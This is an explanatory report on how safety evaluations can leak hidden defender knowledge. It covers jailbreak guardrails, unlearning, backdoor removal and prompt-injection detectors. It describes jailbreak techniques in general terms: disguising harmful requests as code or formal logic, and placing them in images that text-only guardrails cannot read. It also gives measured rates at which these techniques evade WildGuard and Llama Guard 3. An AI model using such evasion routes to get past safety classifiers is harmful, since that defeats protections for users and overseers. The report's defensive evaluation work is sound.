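# Oracle Side Information in Safety Methods: Hidden Defender Knowledge in Unlearning, Jailbreak Defense and Backdoor Removal

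## What a defender knows and what a test can give away

Oracle side information is knowledge about an attack, a dataset or a model that an AI safety method is given in a test but that its real users would not have. This happens easily because the researchers who test a defense usually run the attack too. They know which prompts are hostile, what disguised requests mean and which parts of the data were tampered with, and some of that knowledge can reach the defense before they measure how well it works. The problem occurs in unlearning, jailbreak defense and backdoor removal.

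A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its designers meant it to refuse. Jailbreak defenses screen or rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, monitor the model's internal activity, or check its answer. Researchers evaluate these defenses by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output, and the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses.

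A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. For example, a model might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in the request. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes removing a backdoor during training, when the defender controls the data and the algorithm, from removing it afterwards, when the defender has received a finished model and can change only its parameters.

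Unlearning removes the influence of particular training data, such as the records of people who have asked for deletion. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) calls those records the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set. The standard for success is a retrained reference, a model trained again without the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) points out that retraining often takes too much computation or is practically impossible, hence the need for a less demanding procedure.

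### Side information and the oracle gap

The defender is the person or organisation that applies a safety method to a model in real use. Side information is any fact about the attack, the data or the model that the method uses beyond its stated input. It is oracle side information when it comes from the test's own ground truth, and is therefore correct, but a defender would not have it.

A hypothetical spam filter blocks the rest of a campaign once one message in it looks bad. Its makers test it on 1,000 messages, 200 of them spam, using a file that gives the correct campaign number of every message. The filter catches 190 of the spam messages. A mail administrator has no such file but can guess at campaigns from sender addresses and wording. With those guesses, the same filter catches 120. With no campaign information, it catches 90. In each run, it also blocks 8 of the 800 legitimate messages.

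Write a method as D(x; s), where x is the input and s the side information. Then:

oracle gap = score of D(x; true s) − score of D(x; s the defender can obtain)

For the spam filter the gap is 95% minus 60%, or 35 points. Compared with the run without campaign information, correct campaign numbers add 50 points and the administrator's guesses add 15, so the other 35 are available only in the test. Bad guesses could do worse than no guesses, and the gap would then exceed 50 points. The formula assumes that higher scores are better, so the subtraction is reversed for attack success rates.

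The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same cases at the same benign refusal rate, because any filter catches more spam if it may block more mail. If the administrator's version could block 80 legitimate messages instead of 8, it might catch 160 spam messages. That would cut the apparent gap to 15 points, even though nobody had learned anything new about campaigns. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) handles this by comparing jailbreak detectors at fixed false-alarm rates, first 5% of harmless traffic and then 1%.

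"Oracle side information" is not an established term, and the evidence comes from several literatures that name the problem differently. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, call it data leakage, and their survey found that such errors had affected 329 papers across 17 fields. In computer security, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call it data snooping, which means that a model learns from data typically unavailable in practice. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, say that an evaluation "grants" a defense something to read, and avoid the word "oracle" because other researchers use "jailbreak oracle" for an unrelated object.

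The subtraction also has precedents. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) studies image classifiers that must work on unfamiliar kinds of images. It subtracts the test accuracy with settings chosen in the ordinary way from the test accuracy with settings chosen on the test data, and treats the difference as possible leakage.

Related, more theoretical work studies "privileged information", which a learner has during training but not in use. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt et al., 2026) compares two idealised learners, one that keeps the privileged information when it makes predictions and one that never has it. The difference in their expected error measures the information's potential. For practical use, the better-informed learner must be converted into one that works without the information,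 for instance by averaging its predictions over the likely values of the missing information. This conversion can lose some or all of the benefit, so a large potential doesn't guarantee a gain in use. The same caution applies to a safety method that has been shown to work only with the true s.

### Five points of entry

Side information can enter at design, in training, in the choice of settings, at run time and in scoring.

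A designer who knows which attacks the test will contain can build the method around their traits, even before receiving any data. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, examined six jailbreak defenses and observed that most such defenses were developed against automated attacks, whose output tends to look odd and to sit in a compact suffix. One of the six, a perplexity filter, flags text that a language model finds improbable. It works against suffixes that read as gibberish, but on fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, it made no detections in 3,000 records. Its inventors had acknowledged that limit, which not all designers do. A starker example is a benchmark of handwritten digits in which each group of images is rotated by a different angle. Anyone who knows this can train on rotated digits, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In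 Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, disallowed it.

In training, test information leaks most often through overlap between the training data and the test data. Arp and colleagues distinguish three forms: using the test set in preparatory work, ignoring chronological order so that a detector learns from future data, and cleaning the data with information that nobody would have in practice. The effect can be sizeable. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) leaked 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning data, and its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. More leakage raised the score further, almost in proportion.

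Settings are the thresholds, strengths and internal layers that someone must choose before running a method. Oracle selection means choosing them by their score on the test distribution. Arp and colleagues give the example of a network intrusion detector whose alarm threshold comes from a curve drawn on the test data. An operator facing real, more varied traffic may be unable to find the same operating point.

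At run time, the test fills one of the method's internal inputs with text or labels that would not be available in real use. The spam filter's campaign file is one example. Another is in the work of Zhang and colleagues, who study guardrails that receive the unencoded request behind an encoded attack.

Scoring differs from the other cases because the method itself may use no hidden knowledge while the grader uses it to make the results look better. One way is to drop test items with uncertain labels, which Arp and colleagues warn against; a defender cannot leave out the hard messages. A subtler way arises in unlearning, where researchers can legitimately measure how close a method comes to the retrained reference. But if they produce several unlearned models and report the one closest to the reference, they rely on knowledge a defender lacks, since a defender who had the reference would just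 deploy it.

### Why the usual security rule misses it

Computer security has a firm rule that tests should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883. Its standard statement for machine learning is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also calls for every defense to come with a threat model that states the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A defender may hold back a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single secret vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting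 the expected output from the observed one.

Later work describes in more detail what an attacker may know. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, sort this knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defense, and rank the possibilities within each category. (They describe access to this information through "information extraction oracles", which uses "oracle" in a different sense from this report.) Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, restate the rule for language models, assuming an attacker who knows the system's design and has ample computing power.

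All of this guards against a test that hides too much from the attacker. This section is about what a test may give to the defender. Zhang and colleagues explicitly contrast this question with the one Carlini and colleagues address, and say the older principle does not cover it. Giving the attacker more knowledge than real attackers have makes a defense look worse than it is, which a buyer can tolerate, but giving the defender more knowledge than real defenders have makes the defense look better than it is.

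The 2019 checklist partly covers the defender's side. It warns against testing a defense only with the attacks used to train it, and against training on the tests of general robustness. Both warnings concern training data, and no item covers what information the defense receives about the attack at run time.

Testing a defense against a stronger attack does not necessarily reveal that it relies on information it would lack in real use. Suppose a test gives a guardrail the plain request behind each disguised one. Improving the disguise will not change the guardrail's verdicts, because the disguise is not part of its input. Changing the attack does expose some kinds of hidden knowledge. A filter designed around odd suffixes, for example, fails against ordinary prose, and Pratap and colleagues showed this with jailbreaks already in public circulation, without a specially adapted attacker. But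 a new attack will not expose an advantage that the test renews each time, whether by supplying a hidden text at run time, retuning a threshold for each attack, or having a grader pick the best result.

### Three cases of assumption

Side information is not a fault in itself, and unlearning could not exist without some. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* removes the need for the raw forget set, but its method still needs the trained model, the retain set and auxiliary information saved from the original training. Too little information can also make the task impossible. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* considers methods that receive only the model and the forget set. Two different datasets can produce the same trained model, yet retraining after removing the same records from each can produce very different models. A forget-only method cannot tell which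 of these to aim for. The important questions are whether a defender could have the information and whether the researchers have declared it.

In the best case, a paper states what its defender knows, and the assumption is realistic. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives its defender access to the model's intermediate layers and a small set of harmless and known-malicious prompts, some of them from a public collection, but no actual jailbreaks and no knowledge of the attack type. A company that runs its own model has this access and can obtain such prompts. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which looks for the falsified training labels behind a backdoor, assumes even less knowledge. Its defender sees the images and their labels and may run a public image model over them, but has no subset known to be clean,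 no knowledge of the trigger or the classes involved, and no sign that an attack took place.

The realism of a defender's assumed knowledge is often a matter of degree. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* assumes that the defender knows what the backdoor is for, such as enabling jailbreaks, but not what triggers it. The paper calls this an important assumption and discusses the alternative among its limitations. The assumption holds for a defender who is worried about jailbreaks in particular, but not for one who merely distrusts a downloaded model. Examples of the trigger are harder to get. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) names two practical sources, red teaming (testers who attack the system on purpose) and analysis after an incident, but concedes that an attacker can make such examples scarce. A method that needs them may suit an organisation cleaning up after a known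 attack but be useless for a routine check.

A result that relies on knowledge no defender has can still be useful if it is labeled as such. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle-selected results and not compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle. Such a result can serve as a rough upper bound that shows whether an idea is worth pursuing, because a method that fails even with the true s is unlikely to work with a guess.

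The remaining case is the undeclared grant, where the score depends on oracle side information but nothing in the write-up reveals it, so a reader cannot estimate the gap. It is unclear how common this is, but disclosure is generally poor. Arp and colleagues found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of 30 leading security papers, and only 22% of all the pitfalls they identified were discussed in the text. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls of language-model research in 72 papers and found that 15.7% of those present were discussed. Both counts include many problems unrelated to what a defender knows, so they are better evidence of reporting habits than of how common grants are.

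A missing declaration can sometimes be reconstructed from the method. Pratap and colleagues audited six defenses, three of which came with theorems that state their conditions. For the other three, they identified the property of the attack that each method relies on, predicted how the method would fail without it, and checked the data for that pattern of failures.

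## Letting a guardrail read the request behind a disguised attack

A guardrail is a separate safety classifier that screens prompts before they reach a model. Attackers can get past it by disguising a harmful request, for instance as a programming exercise or a problem in formal logic, so that the classifier misses it but the model can still interpret it. Researchers who test guardrails against such attacks start with plain harmful requests and disguise each one, so they have both versions. A real defender receives only the disguised version. The disguised version is the deployable read, and the plain version is the granted read. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a defense's results improve when the test supplies the plain version.

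### Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's

In a defended system, the guardrail can block a prompt, or the model can decline to answer because of its own safety training. Papers usually report one attack success rate for the whole system, so the guardrail also gets credit for the model's refusals.

The two are easy to separate for a guard gate, a guardrail that either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged. When it blocks, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the prompt, so no prompt can produce both a block and a model refusal. Zhang and colleagues counted blocks by searching the stored responses for that exact sentence, and used a language model as a judge to count refusals among the rest. (A looser search would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks.) This needs no new data, because any team that kept its responses can go back and count.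 Then:

guardrail's share = blocks ÷ (blocks + the model's own refusals)

In one condition, WildGuard, an open text-only guardrail, screened 100 harmful requests disguised as code before they reached InternVL3-8B, a model that accepts both images and text. WildGuard received the disguised text and blocked 28 requests. The model refused 34 of the other 72, but then gave some of the harmful content in 13 of those responses. It answered 35 harmfully without refusing, and the remaining 3 responses were neither harmful nor refusals. WildGuard therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%. Attack success was 48%, counting the 13 partial answers as successes. When WildGuard received the plain requests instead, it blocked 98, the model refused one, and one attack succeeded. WildGuard's share of refusals rose to 99%, and attack success fell to 1%.

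The pattern held for a second model, Pixtral-12B, and for a second disguise, formal logic. With the deployable read, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts in each condition and the models refused 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the combined total. With the granted read, it blocked 98 in every condition.

An attacker can also reduce the share of harmful requests blocked to 0% without disguising them. The team wrote each of 100 harmful requests in plain words inside a picture and left only a neutral instruction in the text field. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests as text but none as pictures, and Llama Guard 3 went from 81 to none. Both guardrails accept only text, so their verdict was the same whatever the picture contained. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests presented the same way. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 99 in either form.

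The damage from this blind spot depends on the model behind the guardrail. InternVL3-8B refused 91 of the 100 pictures by itself, so the system looked nearly as safe with WildGuard as with GuardReasoner-VL, which had all 100 refused. Pixtral-12B is more compliant, and the attack success rate on the pictures was 60% with no guardrail, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

The conditions that give 0% and 41% to 45% can occur in a running system, but the 99% can occur only in a test. All three settings would still have the same description in a typical results table. The team devised this analysis after collecting the data, so they registered two predictions, and both held on 20 new conditions.

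The share divides up refusals and does not measure harm prevented, since a guardrail gets credit for blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Comparing the results with the undefended model corrects for this. On that comparison, WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points with the deployable read and by 38 to 59 with the granted read. It was useful in both cases, but far less so when it read the text a defender would have.

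Pratap and colleagues also examined how much safety comes from the defense and how much from the model, using six open-weight models. Within a single attack method, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense, but this did not hold across methods. A combined score for the model and guardrail is still the right figure for judging the risk of the whole system. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that current filters often block existing jailbreaks, so tests that leave the filter out may overstate the risk. But a buyer can't tell from a combined score how much the guardrail added.

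### Three defenses under both reads

A test can give a defense extra information only if the defense has an internal input separate from the prompt the model receives. Zhang and colleagues compared three defenses with such an input. In a guard gate, that input is the text to be classified, and the verdict depends only on that text.

The second defense, ECSO, comes from Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They had noticed that models often answer a harmful request when an image accompanies it but refuse once the image is gone. On one dataset, most of the models they tested gave harmless responses only about 20% of the time with images and nearly always without them. ECSO uses this in four steps:

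1. The model answers the prompt as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption for the image, guided by the user's query.
4. The model answers the query again from the caption, without the image.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a slot for the query, and a test can fill it with either version of the request.

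SemanticSmooth, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), rewrites the prompt in several ways, has the model answer each rewrite, and decides the outcome by majority vote. Its internal judge has a slot for the query, but the rewrites always start from the disguised prompt. The comparison could not include a fourth defense, SAGE, which wraps safety instructions around the prompt and sends the result to the model, so giving it the plain request would replace the attack.

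The team ran every condition on the same day with the same 100 disguised prompts, so they could compare the two reads prompt by prompt. ECSO does nothing without an image, so they attached an unrelated one, and ECSO's results therefore need a separate baseline. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defense and read | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
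|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, text only | 57 | 39 | 60 | 51 |
| Guard gate, granted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard gate, deployable | 48 | 25 | 44 | 31 |
| SemanticSmooth, granted | 3 | 33 | 3 | 49 |
| SemanticSmooth, deployable | 2 | 30 | 2 | 47 |
| No defense, unrelated image | 50 | 50 | 53 | 43 |
| ECSO, granted | 12 | 26 | 29 | 35 |
| ECSO, deployable | 48 | 43 | 52 | 47 |

Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two reads grant inflation. It equals the oracle gap if the disguised text is the best information a defender can get. Grant inflation is 24 to 47 points for the guard gate and 12 to 36 points for ECSO, with three of the four differences statistically significant. It is −1 to −3 points for SemanticSmooth, which is indistinguishable from zero.

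The granted read distorts ECSO's results the most. With it, ECSO appears to lower attack success by 8 to 38 points. With the deployable read, the changes are −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none of them significant, so there is no evidence that ECSO helps against these attacks. SemanticSmooth is very effective against the code disguise and much less so against formal logic, whichever text its judge receives. The granted read changed 96 of its 100 responses on one model and all 100 on the other, but didn't inflate its results because it almost never changed whether the chosen response was harmful.

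A second run of the whole comparison gave the same ordering. The gaps changed by a median of 3 points, and none of the gate's gaps changed by more than 6. One of ECSO's gaps fell from 23 points to 10, so the size of any single ECSO result is uncertain.

The team also tested ECSO on commercial models, measuring how far attack success fell when they attached an unrelated image, which switches the defense on. The gap between the two reads was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the code disguise, where attack success fell 63 points with the granted read and 3 points, not a significant change, with the deployable one. The granted read inflated the fall by 18 to 60 points in six of seven combinations of model and disguise. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with formal logic, where ECSO did about equally well with either read. However, the two reads were collected on different days, and commercial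 models can change in between. When the team collected both reads together for four of the combinations, the inflation was 23 to 49 points instead of 33 to 60, and the 3-point fall became 11 points, still not significant.

### The step that carries the effect in ECSO

The three defenses differ in many ways besides the position of the slot, so the ordering alone cannot explain the inflation. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested ECSO's three query slots one at a time, putting the plain request in one and leaving the disguised text in the other two. They had registered a prediction that the harm verdict in step 2 would matter most, because it decides whether the defense intervenes and a model shown the plain request should recognise a harmful answer more easily.

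The prediction was wrong. Giving the plain request to the verdict step alone changed attack success by −3, +3, −3 and +4 points in the four conditions, none of which was significant, and giving it to the caption step did no better. With the code disguise, giving it to the final answering step lowered attack success by 18 points on InternVL3-8B and 26 on Pixtral-12B, which was 50% and 113% of the full effect. The share can exceed 100% because the results come from separate runs of models whose output varies. With the formal logic disguise, where the full effect was smaller, no single step made a significant difference.

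In step 4 the model answers whatever text is in the query slot. If that text is the plain harmful request, the disguise is gone and the model is more likely to refuse. With no defense, InternVL3-8B refused 96 of 100 plainly written requests. Pixtral-12B refused only 14, but ECSO's prompt for this step also tells the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way, which may have more effect when the harmful request is stated plainly. The final answer therefore no longer tests the model against the disguised attack. In one worked example, the caption described a mountain landscape unrelated to the request, but the model also received the request in plain words and refused.

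This also helps explain why a better verdict had no effect by itself. A more accurate step 2 only sends more prompts on to step 4, and if that step still contains the disguised text, the disguise may fool the model again. The experiment shows that the answering step is enough to produce a large effect, but the verdict could matter more once step 4 also has the plain request, as it does when a test fills all three slots. Changing one slot at a time cannot rule that out, and on InternVL3-8B the answering step accounts for only about half of the effect.

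Zhang and colleagues extend the explanation to the other defenses. A gate that can read the plain request classifies that request instead of the disguised input, while SemanticSmooth never generates an answer from the plain request. This explanation fits all the results, but they tested it directly only in ECSO.

### How the plain request gets into the test

Researchers can accidentally give a guardrail the request behind a disguised attack. ECSO's published templates have a slot labeled "Original query", and Gou and colleagues define every step of the method as using the query the user sent. That definition is sound, but the label becomes ambiguous when someone adapts ECSO to disguised attacks, because "original query" could mean either the attacker's text or the request the attacker started from. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reference implementation builds every stage from a single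 prompt field, so it cannot distinguish the two. A programmer who ports it faithfully can fill that field from the benchmark's list of plain requests, and the program will run without reporting an error.

They then read the released code of four other test systems and of a widely used benchmark for attacks carried in images. The benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text side by side in each record without labeling which is which. One defense's code creates a plain-text field in the records for one of its attacks but never reads that field. Another defense checks only the model's output, so it has no request field that could receive the wrong text. A third keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, which is the fix the team recommends. These details are more mixed than the abstract's claim that the audit found "the same structural gap".

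The audit found no published result that this fault had inflated. The one actual case is the team's own set of ECSO results on commercial models, collected in May 2026 with ECSO allowed to read the request behind the disguise. The team therefore claims a hazard in how test code represents disguised prompts, not an error across the field. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a toolbox of 13 attacks and 15 defenses, already states the correct convention, defining the input to a preprocessing defense as the attacker's version. But code may not follow a written definition, and the settings that papers report do not record which text filled an internal slot. An outside reader would have to trace that slot through the code to find out.

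*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same group, suggests that the fault can also have little effect on results. It reports that the group's own test code had been giving both ECSO and SemanticSmooth the plain request, and that correcting this changed the attack success rates by only −4 to +7 points. One likely reason is the stricter scoring, which counted a harmful request as successful if any of eleven attacks worked. On that measure, the two defenses still let through 81% to 95% of requests after the correction, so there was little protection to exaggerate.

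A similar leak can come from the benchmark itself. *VLSBench* (2024) showed that in existing safety benchmarks for image-and-text models, the text often reveals the dangerous content of the image, so a model can refuse without examining the image. The paper introduced 2,200 image-text pairs without that leak. Cleaner data would not prevent a guardrail from seeing the request behind a disguised attack, however, because a test program can still pass it that request instead of the attack.

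Developers can legitimately use the plain request when making training data, because they have both the disguised and the plain version at that stage. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes giving a model both versions so that it could recognise the intent and write a safe response for another model to learn from, and a few hundred examples were enough. Using the plain version would be a problem only if the trained model also received it during the test.

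### Harmless traffic and the limits of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues insist that readers check the benign refusal rate alongside every safety figure. On three Gemini models, SAGE with an unrelated image attached had the best safety score, but it refused 74% to 100% of harmless prompts. Some of these refusals came from the image rather than the defense, since attaching it to undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the benign refusal rate from 20% to 79%.

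How often a guardrail blocks harmless requests also depends heavily on the type of request. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests but 78 of 100 chosen to look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 and 10, respectively. GuardReasoner-VL fixed the image blind spot, but it blocked 81 of the 100 suspicious-looking harmless requests when they arrived as pictures.

On undisguised harmless prompts, the granted and deployable reads are the same text, so the choice between them cannot change the benign refusal rate. The choice could matter for harmless prompts that resemble a disguised attack, such as genuine programming exercises, but the comparison of the two reads did not include them. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of harmless requests in plain form but 61% of the same requests inside the code disguise.

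The inflation figures come from three defenses, two open-weight models and two disguises, and the team warns against applying the exact sizes to other systems. Measured attack success also depends on the judge. Four language models that scored the same ECSO responses agreed on the direction of the effect, but their absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four. The guardrail's block counts do not depend on a judge because they come from exact text matches. No other group appears to have replied to the study or repeated it, and the closest follow-up work comes from the same researchers.

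### What a defender could recover instead

A defender who lacks the plain request can try to reconstruct it. *Blind, Not Weak* tested this by having the protected model transcribe any text in an image and restate the request in plain language, then passing the restatement to the guardrail. This did not help WildGuard with the code disguise, where it blocked 28% of the disguised requests and 27% of the restated ones. In the other study, giving WildGuard the true plain requests raised its block rate from 28% to 98%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reconstruction gave this defender almost none of the benefit of having the true request.

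The reconstruction worked better on other attacks. Across nine of them, guardrails blocked 61% to 76% of the restated requests, compared with 97.4% of plain harmful text. For requests hidden in images, a text-only guardrail went from blocking none to blocking 67% to 90%. But giving the guardrail the transcribed text also made it block more harmless prompts, by 9 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 69 for WildGuard.

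When the guardrail screened both the transcribed or disguised text and the restatement, attack success fell further, to between 43% and 69% under the any-of-eleven scoring. Most guardrails then refused far more harmless prompts, and the stricter ones refused 83% to 91% of them. None of the 30 configurations kept both attack success at or below 40% and benign refusals under 70%. A decoder ten times larger did not remove this trade-off, though the team tested it on only nine of the eleven attacks.

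Alternatively, a guardrail may already extract the meaning of a disguised request but fail to act on it. In that case the defender would need a better decision rule, and decoding would add little. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training a probe, a small classifier, on the internal activity of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to tell harmful plain prompts from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to 19 kinds of disguise.

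At first the probe seemed to detect harmful content in 17 of the 19 disguises for one guardrail and 12 for the other. Much of that signal came from prompt length, because harmful and harmless prompts differed in length and the disguises preserved the difference. Controlling for length reduced the counts to 6 and 7, and a further check against disguises the underlying model could not decode reduced both to 4.

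The probe also had a hidden advantage, since the disguised test prompts were versions of the plain prompts used to train it. For text broken up by invisible characters, the probe indicated that the two guardrails had registered the harmful content but let the prompt through in 17 and 23 cases per 100. When the team tested the probe only on requests absent from its training data in any form, the counts fell to 8 and 7. This was the only disguise for which such failures persisted in both guardrails. The probe gave no usable signal for genuine ciphers, so whether the guardrails had recovered any of their content remains unknown.

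## Knowing the attack family in advance

An attack family is a group of attacks built with the same technique, such as role-play scenarios or strings of odd characters found by a search program. A detector trained on examples from a family learns what they have in common, which gives it an advantage when its makers test it on more attacks from that family, but not against a new technique. Training on known attacks is still sensible, because attackers reuse them and public collections contain thousands. The examples become oracle side information only when someone uses the resulting test score to predict performance against attacks not yet in any collection.

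A detector can also learn to tell apart the sources of its training examples instead of learning to recognise attacks. If the malicious prompts all come from one collection of role-play jailbreaks and the harmless ones from an archive of office emails, the detector could get every prompt right just by recognising office emails. That would be useless in practice, where harmless messages come in every format. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because its prompts come from the same two collections.

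### An early measure from image recognition

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to score defenses against attacks they had not been trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* deals with attacks that distort a picture until an image classifier misreads it. The usual protection is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures. The researchers' measure, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares a defense with classifiers trained specifically against the attack in question:

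UAR = 100 × (sum of the defense's accuracies under the attack) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies reached by training against that attack)

Both sums run over the same distortion strengths. If the defense's accuracies add up to 120 and those of the informed classifiers to 240, the score is 50. A score near 100 means that the defense does about as well without knowing the attack as the informed classifiers do. The oracle gap is a difference and UAR is a ratio, but both compare an informed result with an uninformed one.

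The researchers supplemented the attacks then in common use with new distortions, such as artificial fog and snow. They found that training against one or several kinds of distortion did not protect a classifier against the others, and that the common attacks, which all cap the size of the change to the pixels, gave highly correlated results. Passing several of those common tests was therefore little more evidence of robustness than passing one. The same doubt applies to language models when evaluators count attack families without checking how much they differ.

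### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how far ordinary tests overstate the performance of detectors for malicious prompts. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model processes, such as an email or a tool's output. The harmless ones include emails from the Enron archive and several collections of everyday instructions.

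The main detector is a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. It takes the model's internal activity at the end of the user's message and computes a weighted sum, which becomes a score for how likely the prompt is to be malicious. Fomin tested it first in the ordinary way, by splitting the pooled prompts into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. The alternative, leave-one-dataset-out testing, works as follows:

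1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset and pool the scores.

(Fomin merged one very small dataset with a closely related one, so there were 17 rounds.)

The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

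The probe's AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and fell by 8.4 points, to 0.912, when each dataset was left out in turn. The share of pairs it ranked the wrong way round therefore rose from about one in 250 to about one in 11. Three other models had similar or larger gaps, although all had scored above 0.99 in the ordinary test. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B (though the last model's rounded AUCs, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9 points). For these three models, Fomin chose the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which if anything makes their gaps look smaller.

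The averages combine datasets with very different results. On jayavibhav, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same collection to 69.1% when it had not. On the password attacks, it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. On a third collection, safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two accuracies for each dataset were measured on different samples of it. Success on one model also does not carry over to another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

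Some of the pooled gap arises because each dataset is scored by a different probe, and the probes' scores differ in scale. The best alarm threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The gap should include this effect, because a defender who must set a single threshold for all traffic would face it too.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also be too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these duplicates were harmless prompts, so the probes had already seen some of the "new" harmless prompts in training. Fomin also warns that the test understates the gap if the datasets were built in similar ways. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the test can overstate or understate the gap.

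The probe is still useful despite the lower figures. With thresholds set so that both detectors flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections from datasets it wasn't trained on, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard 3. On plain harmful requests, which are Llama Guard 3's specialty, the probe caught 63.9%, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard 3.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

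Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For those eleven, recognising the dataset is enough to classify a prompt correctly. To measure how easy that is, Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

This shows that the information is there, but not that the detector uses it. Datasets about different subjects should be easy to tell apart in any case. Fomin therefore looked at what the detector relies on, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. A detector trained on these features gives each one a coefficient, which is its weight in the final score. Fomin's retention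 measure asks how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) ÷ w_j )

Here w_j is the coefficient of feature j after training on all datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient after training without dataset i. Taking the minimum scores each feature's stability by its worst case. A value near 1 suggests that the feature is a sign of malice across datasets. A value near 0 means the feature mattered only because of one dataset, and a negative value means that removing one dataset reverses the direction in which the feature counts.

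Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% for Gemma-3-27B. Stricter or looser cutoffs would put the Llama figure anywhere from 14% to 56%. Eight of the 14 were about as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones. The other six also depended on particular datasets, but checking how often they occurred in each class would not have exposed them, because they were much more common in malicious prompts and so looked like real signs of an attack. One of the six kept only 3% of its coefficient when the jayavibhav dataset was removed.

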